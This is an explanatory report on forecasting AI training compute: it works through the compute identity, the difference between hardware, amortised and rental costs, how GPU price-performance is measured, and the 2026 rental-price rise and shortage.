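# Forecasting training compute: what a fixed budget buys each year, and what limits spending more

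## What is being forecast, and the equation behind it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Training repeatedly adjusts a neural network's parameters (the numerical weights that determine its output) in response to data, and each adjustment takes many multiplications and additions. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier, took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, according to the database of Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. As of September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a billion times as many as AlexNet.

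A forecast of training compute estimates how much compute training runs will use in a future year. Training with more compute has generally produced better models, so the forecast is a rough guide to what later models may be able to do.

FLOP, a count of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the rate at which hardware performs them. The difference is like that between distance and speed. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers have used for training, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Running at that speed for a year, it would perform about 3 × 10²² FLOP.

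Which computation counts as training compute is partly a matter of convention. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, providers of general-purpose AI models should generally count all the computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. That covers the main training phase, later fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic training data that the developer keeps private, including discarded samples. Developers may leave out evaluations and experiments that only inform the researchers. A company's yearly computing bill is therefore much larger than the cost of its largest training run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, but that sum covers experiments and serving customers as well as training.

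There are two common ways to estimate the total for a given model. One starts from the model's design. For a standard language model that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. (Each parameter takes two operations to process a token and about four more to work out the adjustment.) In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens requires 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The other way starts from the hardware, and forecasters need it because it links compute to spending.

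### From dollars to operations

The hardware count multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × duration

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips are sometimes idle while they wait for data from memory or other chips. The European Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples. In one, a language model trained for 370,000 H100-hours uses about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

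The hardware budget is the money a developer pays up front for the chips and equipment that a run uses. Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, in FLOP/s per dollar, and its inverse is the price per FLOP/s. Dividing the budget by that price gives the peak speed of the whole cluster, so the first two terms above collapse into one:

training compute = (hardware budget ÷ price per FLOP/s) × utilisation × duration

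The units are consistent, because dividing dollars by dollars per FLOP/s gives FLOP/s, and multiplying by seconds gives FLOP. The equation is true of every training run by definition, so a forecast built on it can be wrong only if its inputs are wrong.

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on H100s. *GATE* (2025), a paper presenting Epoch AI's model of AI investment and economic growth, uses round figures of $30,000 and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip. At that price, $1 billion buys about 33,300 chips with a combined peak of 3.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the cluster delivers 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Over a 100-day run, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a little under a quarter of the estimate for Grok 4's training compute.

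This calculation counts only the chips. A cluster of that size also needs cooling, power delivery and fast connections between the chips, as *GATE* points out. If that equipment took half of the billion, the result would halve to about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### How the growth splits

In *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is 4x to 6x a year. "Frontier" models are the five largest by training compute at any given time. For a wider set of notable models, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4x a year since 2010 and attributes most of it to increased spending.

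Because the identity is a product, the growth factors of its terms multiply. Price-performance contributes about 1.4x a year. Epoch AI's estimates vary around that value, from 1.35x in its analysis of run lengths to 1.49x since 2023 in its analysis of chip sales. Longer runs contribute another 1.4x or so, because training time for frontier language models has grown at about that rate since 2020. Together the two make 1.96x. Dividing the total growth of 5x a year by 1.96 leaves about 2.5x a year, most of which must come from larger hardware budgets.

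To compare how much each factor contributes to growth, forecasters take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. In base 10, a growth factor of 5 has a logarithm of 0.699, and the three parts contribute 0.146, 0.146 and 0.407. On this measure, the remainder accounts for 58% of the growth and the other two for 21% each. Adding the percentage increases understates the growth, because 40%, 40% and 155% sum to 235%, while compute rises by 400%.

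The 2.5x is a residual, so any error in the other figures changes it. It would be 2.0x or 3.1x at the ends of Epoch AI's interval for total growth. It also includes any change in utilisation. Epoch AI found weak evidence, from only 22 models, that utilisation has risen by about 1.1x a year, which would leave about 2.3x for budgets.

That analysis divides the growth differently, and readers often mistake its parts for the ones above. Across the 63 models it covers, all released since 2018 and among the ten largest at release, the number of chips grew by 1.69x a year, training time by 1.53x and the speed of each chip by 1.41x. Speed per chip grew at nearly the same rate as price-performance, but it is a different quantity, because a faster chip may also cost more. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's recent GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 at about 5.5 times the price after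 inflation, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. A forecaster who used 200 instead of 37 in the identity would overstate what a budget buys by more than fivefold.

The slower growth in chip numbers is also a reason not to rely too heavily on 2.5x. Part of the gap comes from the longer period and the larger group of models, and part from missing data, since the three factors multiply to only about 3.6x while training compute for the same group grew by about 4.2x. Both splits still indicate that developers have scaled up mainly by buying more hardware, because chip numbers are the largest factor in each.

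### The trap in "training cost"

Reports of what a model cost to train usually give something other than the hardware budget. Chips outlast a single run, so an accountant charges each run only for the part of their useful life that it occupies. This is the amortised cost. In its simplest form:

amortised cost = hardware budget × duration ÷ useful life of the hardware

If the $1 billion cluster lasts four years, a 100-day run uses about 7% of its life and has an amortised cost of about $68 million. The same gap appears at the frontier, where *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report from Epoch AI, describes hardware investments of billions of dollars and amortised costs in the hundreds of millions.

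Amortised cost already includes the length of the training run. If run length grows by 1.4x a year and hardware budgets by 2.5x, amortised cost grows by 3.5x. Multiplying that by 1.4x for price-performance gives almost exactly the observed 5x annual growth in training compute. Multiplying by growth in run length again gives 6.9x a year, which makes the forecast about five times too high after five years.

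The mistake is easy to make because sources seldom say which cost they mean. Epoch AI states that training costs are rising by 3.5x a year but does not define the term on its dashboard. The arithmetic fits amortised cost, though that is an inference, and *AI in 2030* has training costs rising by only 2.5x a year. Korinek (2024) makes a similar split in a footnote to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*. He starts from compute that doubles every six months, which is a 16-fold rise in two years. He then takes out a doubling of chip efficiency over the same period and attributes the remaining eightfold rise to spending, which almost triples each year. His calculation does not include training duration, so "spending" must include the cost of using the chips for longer.

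### Why the split matters

At 5x a year, training compute grows a thousandfold in about 4.3 years. At 1.4x a year, the rate that price-performance alone would sustain, the same increase takes about 20 years. A forecast that extends the 5x trend therefore assumes bigger budgets and longer training runs as well as better technology. Over those 4.3 years, on the split above, the computing speed a dollar buys would grow about fourfold. The hardware budget would have to grow about 55-fold, from $1 billion to $55 billion in the example, and the run would have to lengthen from 100 days to about 14 months. Neither budgets nor run lengths can grow indefinitely. Run length will probably stop growing first, because a developer that starts a very long run commits to chips and methods that go out of date before the run ends.

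### What a "fixed cost" can mean

The amount of training compute a fixed sum will buy in ten years depends on what the sum pays for.

With a fixed hardware budget, the developer buys $1 billion of chips each year and trains on them for 100 days. If utilisation holds steady, only price-performance changes, so compute grows by about 1.4x a year. If the developer also lengthens the run by 1.4x a year, compute grows by about 2x a year and the thousandfold increase arrives in about 10 years, but by then a single run would last more than eight years. A sensible long-term forecast therefore has to fix the run length as well as the budget.

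If the budget fixes a run's amortised cost, the hardware required is worth much more than the budget. For example, if a 100-day run has an amortised cost of $1 billion and the hardware lasts four years, the developer must have a cluster worth about $14.6 billion. Extending the run no longer increases training compute, because a run twice as long can use only half as many chips for the same cost. Compute again grows with price-performance, at about 1.4x a year, unless the useful life of hardware changes.

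The third possibility is a fixed rental bill. The rental price is the hourly price of using one chip, and it covers the owner's electricity, financing and profit as well as wear on the chip. The purchase price of a $30,000 chip, spread over four years of continuous use, comes to about 86 cents an hour; the table below assumes an illustrative rent of $3. Rents also rise during shortages. If demand pushed the hourly price from $3 to $4, a fixed bill would buy a quarter less compute even if the chip's purchase price stayed the same. Growth under a fixed rental bill can therefore stay above or below 1.4x for years.

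| What $1 billion pays for | Training compute at 40% utilisation | What increases it over time |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware budget, 100-day run | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Better price-performance; longer runs, if allowed |
| Amortised cost, four-year hardware life | 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Better price-performance; longer hardware life |
| Rental bill at $3 per H100-hour | 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | More FLOP/s per dollar of rent |

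The compute totals for the same billion dollars, spent on the same chips, differ by a factor of almost 15. Two forecasts of what a fixed budget buys can therefore differ by that much even when they agree on all the facts. The first row is the best starting point because, with run length held constant, it isolates the effect of cheaper hardware.

### The order of work

The identity also sets the order in which a forecaster works. The first step is to estimate how the price of computation has fallen and how far it can keep falling, because this gives the growth that would occur even if nobody spent more. The second is to estimate the hardware budget and the level at which spending can no longer outgrow the revenue or the economy that pays for it. These steps show only what developers could afford, so the forecaster then checks whether the chips, electricity and buildings will exist in time,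 and whether a single run can use them all within an acceptable duration. The lowest of these limits in each year sets that year's forecast. The last step is to test the method on the past, for instance on the very fast trend that OpenAI published in 2018, and see how wrong it would have been.

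## Measuring how much computation a dollar buys

The growth factor of 1.4x a year for price-performance is a rounded middle value. Epoch AI's estimates range from about 26% to 49% a year, depending on the chips and the period, and other analysts' results vary more widely. Over ten years, growth of 26% a year multiplies the computation a dollar buys by 10, while growth of 49% multiplies it by 54. Analysts mostly agree on the facts about individual chips, but their rates differ because they make different choices about which chips to include, which number format to measure speed in, which price to use, how much of the surrounding equipment to count, how to adjust for inflation, and whether to give widely sold chips more weight.

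### Which chips

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first designed to draw images but which also suit the repetitive arithmetic of neural networks. In a study for Epoch AI, *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022) merged two existing datasets, then removed duplicates and chips from before 2006, whose speeds they could not verify. That left 470 GPUs from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, released between 2006 and 2021. Across these GPUs, FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72), which is growth of about 33% a year.

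The rate was different for narrower sets of GPUs. Among 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train well-known machine-learning models, FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.07 years (40% growth a year). Among the 57 GPUs that offered the most FLOP/s per dollar in the month of their release or later, it doubled every 2.95 years (26% growth a year).

The best-value chips improved most slowly. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that the faster rate for machine learning partly reflected a change in what researchers bought, because older machine-learning models ran on GPUs of middling value and later ones ran on some of the best available. A developer that had always bought the best value would have gained only 26% a year. The machine-learning sample is also small, and the rate for all GPUs falls well within its interval for the doubling time (1.54 to 3.13 years). They settled on a doubling time of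 about 2.5 years and thought anything below 2 or above 3 implausible.

### Which number format

A GPU's peak speed depends on the length of the numbers it calculates with. A 32-bit number holds more digits than a 16-bit one and takes more circuitry to multiply. Developers once trained mainly in 32-bit arithmetic but have since moved to shorter formats. Nvidia added tensor cores for these formats, which are circuits specialised for matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of the computation in training. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's H200 has a peak speed of 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The usual figure for the similar H100, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, is about 15 times as high because it is for 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores.

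The number format can change the growth rate of price-performance as well as its level. In a 2019 analysis that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu cite, Bergal found that price-performance doubled every 4.4 years in 32-bit arithmetic (17% a year), every 3.0 years in 16-bit (26%), and every 1.8 years in 16-bit with a combined multiply-and-add step (47%). Hobbhahn and Besiroglu measured speed in 32-bit and found almost the same trend in 16-bit for the 91 GPUs with data on both speed and price. They attributed Bergal's fastest result to a sample of only nine chips.

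The choice of number format matters a great deal for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which began to sell in volume in late 2024. The Blackwell Ultra chip has a 32-bit peak of 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, only 19% above the H200's. If it costs over 19% more than the H200, a 32-bit series shows price-performance falling, even though the newer chip is far better value for training. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) is a widely available 32-bit series. Its notes include a warning that training usually relies on faster, lower-precision arithmetic.

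One remedy is to multiply a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. Epoch AI uses this measure, called Total Processing Performance, in its current series. A chip that doubles its speed only by halving the length of its numbers scores the same as before. But the result is in bit-operations, so a forecaster who needs FLOP has to convert it back. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can get about twice as many operations from the same bit-operations, but each is less precise, so a forecast that counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally may overstate the benefit.

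### Which price, and for how much equipment

Most data-centre chips have no public list price. Epoch AI takes the release prices in its general hardware dataset from sources such as news coverage and price archives. For its newer sales series, it uses reported deals, executives' statements and the value of orders to estimate what buyers were paying around the time each chip began to ship in volume.

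A chip's release price doesn't reflect later price changes. Epoch AI puts the H100's price at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. That decline alone improved the chip's price-performance by 15% before adjusting for inflation. Epoch AI records only one price for each of the other chips in the series, so its data leave out later discounts and the premiums buyers pay during shortages.

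Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips have no ordinary sale price for the period of the series, because they mostly serve their owners' data centres. Epoch AI instead counts what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, whereas for Nvidia's chips it counts the sale price, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin. On this basis, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e in late 2025 bought 5.9 times the performance of a dollar spent on an H100, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. If an outside customer had to pay about two and a half times Google's cost, the advantage over the GB300 would disappear. The TPU figure is therefore right for forecasting what Google can train with a billion dollars, but too high for a start-up with the same budget.

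The analyst also has to decide which parts of the hardware to include in the price. In one comparison, Epoch AI counts only the chip or the module it sits on. In another, it divides the price of a DGX, Nvidia's ready-made server with eight GPUs, by eight, so the price per GPU includes a share of the server and the connections between chips. Neither price includes the building or its power supply.

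Including more equipment in the cost always lowers computation per dollar, but it can raise or lower its growth rate. Suppose a $30,000 chip needs $10,000 of other equipment, and its successor is twice as fast and costs $45,000. For the chip alone, computation per dollar rises by 33%. For the whole system, it rises by 45% if the other equipment still costs $10,000, and by 23% if the new chip needs $20,000 of equipment.

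### Inflation

Adjusting for inflation raises the growth rate of computation per dollar, because a chip that stays at $30,000 while other prices rise has become cheaper in real terms. In Epoch AI's sales series, the adjustment raises the rate only slightly, from 45% to 49% a year.

No price index fits AI hardware well. Our World in Data chose US consumer prices because they show what else the money could have bought, as does Epoch AI in its sales series. The comparison based on DGX servers uses an index of producer prices for the data industry. Whichever index an analyst picks, the budget and the price need to treat inflation the same way. A forecaster who projects next year's budget in dollars not adjusted for inflation, then applies the inflation-adjusted 49% rate, counts inflation twice.

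### Weighting chips by what buyers spend

A plain trend line gives a chip that sold in the millions the same weight as one that hardly sold. Epoch AI's 2026 series avoids this by working out what all the chips sold in a quarter offered per dollar:

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

Each sum runs over the chips sold in that quarter, and the result is an average that weights each chip by its share of spending. The series covers 24 chips from six designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Google and Huawei, and runs from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025. Over that time, performance per dollar rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% for the annual rate.

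Growth was very uneven. The table gives averages of Epoch AI's quarterly figures, scaled so that an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.33 | 79% |

Until mid-2024 the average rose by only 6% a year, because buyers were spending most of their money on the same chip, the H100. It then roughly doubled in a year as they moved to Blackwell. Almost all the improvement came from the change in what buyers bought, since the figures for individual chips hardly changed. The GB200, the first Blackwell product in the series, went from 1.72 to 1.76 on this scale between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. By the last quarter of 2025 buyers had nearly finished switching, and the average rose by only 2.5%.

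The 49% is therefore an average over a single change of chip generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because the data stay flat and then climb suddenly. The confidence interval comes from resampling the data for these three years, so it does not account for uncertainty about the size or timing of the next generation's gain.

The weighting affects the level more than the trend. If each of the six chip categories that Epoch AI reports for late 2025 had equal weight, the average would be 2.96 instead of 2.33, because the cheap in-house chips would count as much as Nvidia's. Counting only the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists by name lowers the last quarter's average by 8%, to 2.13, but hardly changes the fitted growth rate, which stays at about 48% a year. Pricing TPUs and Trainium at cost thus makes computation look somewhat cheaper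 than it is for most buyers, but it does not explain the rapid growth.

For the newer chips, dividing 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations by 16 gives about 8.8 × 10¹⁰ 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar, or 2.6 times as much as an H100 at $30,000. A 100-day run at 40% utilisation on the $1 billion cluster in the earlier example would then perform about 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10²⁶. This is an upper estimate, because it assumes that every chip does as well in 16-bit arithmetic as in its best format.

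### Why the published rates differ

Epoch AI's other estimates are lower. Rahman (2024) estimated that performance per dollar improves around 30% each year, and Epoch AI repeated that figure for leading AI chips when it launched its hardware database. The 2022 dataset gives 33%, and Epoch AI assumes 35% in its analysis of run lengths.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. Rahman published in October 2024, before Blackwell had reached buyers in quantity, and Epoch AI's sales series would have shown growth of just 6% a year if it had ended a few months earlier. A 15-year dataset covers several GPU generations, so one good or bad stretch has little effect on its slope. The 2022 dataset also gives each GPU equal weight, includes many that nobody used for AI, and records their performance in 32-bit arithmetic, which leaves out most of what tensor cores contribute.

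The evidence that progress has sped up from about 33% to 49% a year is weak. Epoch AI finds that computation per dollar rose 37-fold between the P100 of 2016 and the GB300. Over nine years, that is also about 49% a year, whereas growth of 33% would have produced only a 13-fold gain. Two chips are little evidence of a trend, and one of them was the newest available, but the comparison suggests that much of the gap between the old and new rates comes from what analysts measured. A long-range forecast can reasonably keep 1.4x a year as its central value, with about 1.3x and 1.5x as alternatives. Starting from the very high growth of 2025 would be a mistake.

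Epoch AI also finds that the 16-bit speed of machine-learning hardware has risen by 36% a year. This rate does not account for price and falls within the range of the price-performance estimates only by coincidence.

### Peak speed and achieved speed

All these series use the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets. Real training runs are slower, and the utilisation term in the forecaster's equation corrects for this only if utilisation stays the same from one chip to the next. It may not, because it depends on the software, the model's design, memory bandwidth and the network between chips. For example, if a new chip offers 2.3 times the peak speed per dollar, but its memory bandwidth has grown more slowly and utilisation falls from 40% to 32%, the developer gets only 1.84 times as much computation per dollar.

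Achieved speed can also grow faster than peak speed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 analysis of agentic inference, the running of AI models that carry out tasks in many steps. The world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the peak computing capacity of its chips grew 2.6-fold. This is weak evidence about training, but it shows that a chip's specifications can be a poor guide to the performance its owner gets. For training, the safest course is to measure utilisation separately for each chip generation and not to add an efficiency gain to price-performance if utilisation already includes it.

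### What renters pay

Many developers rent their chips, and rental prices respond to demand within weeks, while purchase prices change more slowly. When demand raises rents, a fixed rental budget can buy less computation even while chips are improving.

The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 an hour to $2.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). The report draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 participants in the rental market by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres. Each price is the midpoint of a range that leaves out the cheapest and most expensive quarters of the market. In SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which also gives past prices, the latest one-year range, for April 2026, is $2.10 to $2.70, with a midpoint of $2.40.

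The effect on a $1 billion rental budget is simple to work out:

- At $1.70 an hour, it buys 588 million H100-hours, enough to run about 245,000 chips for 100 days. At 40% utilisation they perform about 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
- At $2.35 an hour, it buys 426 million H100-hours, enough for about 177,000 chips. They perform about 6.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

After the 38% price rise, the same budget buys 28% less computation on the same chip. The number of hours it buys is the budget divided by the hourly price, and 1 ÷ 1.38 is about 0.72.

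The rise looks less extraordinary over a longer period, because it only returned the price to about its level in the second quarter of 2024. One-year contracts cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023, according to SemiAnalysis, and the price then fell for more than two years. Between early 2023 and April 2026, an H100 became only about 21% cheaper to rent, even though it was an old chip by then and forecasters had expected its rent to collapse once Blackwell arrived.

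Higher rents also make buying more attractive. The rent for an H100 in continuous use reaches the chip's 2025 purchase price of $26,000 after about 21 months at $1.70 an hour, or 15 months at $2.35. This comparison understates the cost of buying because it leaves out the server, the building and the electricity, but it shows why a rise in rents affects a small developer much more than a company that already owns its chips.

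### Why rental indices disagree

Readings from the same year can give quite different impressions of the H100's price.

| What the figure measures | Date | Price per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contracts, midpoint (SemiAnalysis) | April 2026 | $2.40 |
| Composite of contract and short-term prices (SemiAnalysis) | March 2026 | $2.80 |
| Completed rentals from specialist providers | 16 October 2026 | $2.74 |
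| Advertised on-demand rates, median | 12–18 October 2026 | $3.53 |

The last two come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). On-demand rental has no fixed term, and the customer pays by the hour. An advertised rate is what a provider asks, while a completed rental's rate is what a customer paid, often for a larger quantity. The median advertised rate comes from only 36 listings. The completed rentals are from "neoclouds", firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, and exclude the large general cloud companies.

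The indices also disagree about the direction of change. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the one-year contract price rose by 38%, while SemiAnalysis' composite index slipped from $2.84 to $2.80. The composite gives extra weight to the largest cloud companies. SemiAnalysis explains that providers also tend to keep on-demand prices fixed for long periods, so a rise in demand first reduces the number of available chips. By February 2026, on-demand H100s had sold out. A price at which nobody can rent a chip is of little use to a forecaster, so the contract price is the better guide for that period.

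Contract length has no consistent effect on rental prices. Customers normally get a discount for longer contracts, but in April 2026 Silicon Data (2026), a firm that sells price data on AI computing, found that long contracts were hardly cheaper than on-demand rental and sometimes cost more, because buyers were paying to be sure of having chips. The usual discount did appear in China, where Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports an October quote of 84,000 yuan a month per unit for a five-year lease (about 14.6 yuan per GPU-hour), against 87,000 yuan for one year.

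A price index can also move because the mix of GPUs in it has changed. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks posted prices from 75 providers. The median for the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the group with the H100, H200 and A100 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. The newest group contains both the B200, a data-centre chip, and the RTX 5090, a much cheaper card for gaming PCs. If more providers list B200s, the median rises even when no provider has raised a price.

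The measured change in rent also depends on the starting month. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* cites data from the price-tracking start-up Ornn showing that the H100's rent rose by 63% in a single month in the spring of 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites Ornn figures that put the rise from January to October at 35%. Rents for newer chips had risen far more, by 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200. An H100 index therefore understates how much rents rose in 2026 for developers who needed recent hardware.

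The price of using AI models is no substitute for any of these measures. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that GPU rental prices had risen during the year while the price of tokens, the units of text AI companies bill for, had plunged. He attributed the fall to cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which makes a chip-hour cheaper.

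### A shortage or a break in the trend?

The case for a shortage starts with the H100, which was the same chip in March 2026 as in October 2025. Its rent rose because more people wanted it and few chips were available. SemiAnalysis attributes the demand mainly to AI agents and to image and video generation. It reports that, across the market, customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September 2026. Older chips became more expensive to rent along with new ones. Ornn's October data put rents for every GPU in the sample 9% to 143% above what a steady loss of value over six years would imply. If better technology were setting prices, the older chips should have been losing value fastest.

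By the end of the year, there were signs that GPU rents were easing. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX, which rents out part of its AI data centres, cut its price for smaller Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per GPU to between $10 and $12. tradingcenter.it's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* relays an estimate that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell by 10% in November. It also relays Musk's claim that prices were still rising for large, well-connected clusters, which big training runs need. Musk has such clusters to rent out, so his word alone is weak evidence, but the distinction is sensible. In early December, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 relayed reports in *周末鬼故事多一則？* that prices for multi-year leases had dropped sharply and that some AI companies were reselling capacity they did not need.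 The main price indices had stayed fairly stable, though they draw mostly on prices from neoclouds.

There is also a case that the change will last. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers raised their prices in early 2026 by much more than the increase in the cost of scarce memory chips. This makes hardware more expensive to buy as well as to rent, but Epoch AI's sales series ends in 2025, too early to show it. SemiAnalysis also expected the rise to cause further increases, as providers rushed to secure hardware before prices went up again. The firm has inside knowledge of the market, but it also sells price data and helps to arrange rentals, and the price cuts late in the year weaken the strongest version of its view.

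The trend in performance per dollar seems to be continuing in 2026 despite a shortage of computation. Rental prices alone can't show that the trend has ended, because they include both the cost of providing computation and the extra profit providers can earn during a shortage. Purchase prices would show that it had if a new generation of chips offered little more performance per dollar than the one before. No published series yet covers enough of 2026 to test this.

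A shortage can still last long enough to make a forecast wrong. RenewEconomy's *Spitting chips*, an analysis from July 2026, forecasts that supply will catch up with demand around 2028 and that rents for older chips will then fall towards the cost of running them. The author calls the figures for 2027 and 2028 directional, so the date is a rough guide.

If chips improve by 49% a year, a 38% rise in rents cancels about 10 months of progress for a renter. If they improve by 40% a year, it cancels almost 12 months. If rents later return to their earlier relation to costs, the renter recovers the lost progress and the long-run growth rate is unchanged. A forecast of how much computation $1 billion will rent in 2027 should therefore start from current contract quotes for the chips and cluster size in question, while a forecast for the 2030s should start from the trend in purchase prices.

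## Projecting the price of computation

A growth rate measured from past prices can continue only if its causes do. Some of these causes can keep making computation cheaper for years, while others produce only one large gain.

### What has made computation cheaper

The oldest cause of the falling price of computation is that transistors, the tiny switches in a chip's circuits, have shrunk. Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, and more of them fit on the same area of silicon. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. The doubling time has since lengthened to two years, according to *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*. Manufacturers can shrink transistors again with each new process, but each step now takes longer.

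Designers have also devoted more of each chip to the arithmetic that neural networks need. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 GPUs that Nvidia released up to 2025. An ordinary GPU core performs one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, while each of Nvidia's first tensor cores, introduced in 2017, performed 64 of each. According to *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026), this raised peak speed eightfold, to 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about 80 times the speed of the GPU that trained AlexNet.

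Nvidia can add matrix circuits only once, but it could still remove some of the circuitry around them. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculate that an H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs in a clock cycle, while a 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip's transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is about ten times as many as the multiplication requires. More specialised chips could eliminate some of this excess, but they would be useful for fewer tasks.

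Shorter number formats also save circuitry, because the number of adders in a multiplier grows with the square of the number of significant digits. *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019) gives 576 adders for the standard 32-bit format, 121 for the standard 16-bit format and 64 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format that Google uses in its own chips. These are the squares of 24, 11 and 8, the number of significant binary digits in each format. In practice, halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's speed. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate that this kind of specialisation has improved price-performance up to tenfold.

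Precision can't keep halving for long. Nvidia's Blackwell chips already support 4-bit numbers, which leaves only two more halvings before a number is a single bit. If each halving doubled the speed, the two would multiply it by four, about as much as four years of growth at 1.4x a year. The real gain would be smaller, because very short numbers cover such a narrow range that the chip has to store extra information with them. On Blackwell, each block of 16 or 32 numbers shares an 8-bit scaling factor, so a 4-bit number takes up 4.5 or 4.25 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider further reductions an implausible source of continued growth. They also criticise "Huang's law", a popular measure of Nvidia's progress that compares 16-bit speeds on old chips with 4-bit speeds on new ones and gives almost twice the growth rate they find.

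A projection in bit-operations mostly avoids this problem. However, the 4-bit speed of Nvidia's B300 is 3.1 times its 8-bit speed, so its bit-operation count is 56% higher in 4-bit arithmetic than in 8-bit. A developer that still trains in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic does not benefit from the difference.

Chips have also become larger. The machines that print circuits onto silicon can expose only a limited area at once, which limits the size of a single piece, or die. Nvidia's largest dies had nearly reached that limit, so with Blackwell the company began joining several dies in one package. This raises speed per chip more than speed per dollar, because a package with twice as much silicon also costs more to make. Buyers gain mainly because smaller dies have fewer defects. For the fastest Nvidia GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025, 16-bit speed grew by 68.7% a year and the launch price by 22.7%,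 according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Dividing the two growth factors shows that speed per dollar grew by about 37% a year, without adjusting for inflation.

Across all the data-centre GPUs in the study, 16-bit speed per dollar grew by 40.8% a year, or about 470-fold over 18 years. Roughly a factor of ten came from 16-bit circuits and tensor cores. Without that factor, growth would have been about 24% a year, which is a crude estimate of how fast price-performance might improve without another comparable one-time gain.

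There is some reason to expect another advance like tensor cores. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* describes how technologies tend to follow S-curves, with rapid improvement followed by a plateau, and how a series of these curves can look like steady exponential growth over a long period. On this view, tensor cores were one of many such curves. Nobody can name the next one with confidence, though, and a forecaster who assumes 1.4x a year for the next decade is assuming that designers will find it in time.

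### Improvement with time or with production

Higher production volume also lowers prices, though its effect is harder to isolate. Designing a new chip costs the same whether the company sells a thousand or a million, so the design cost per chip falls as sales rise. Manufacturers also learn from experience to waste less material and make fewer defective chips.

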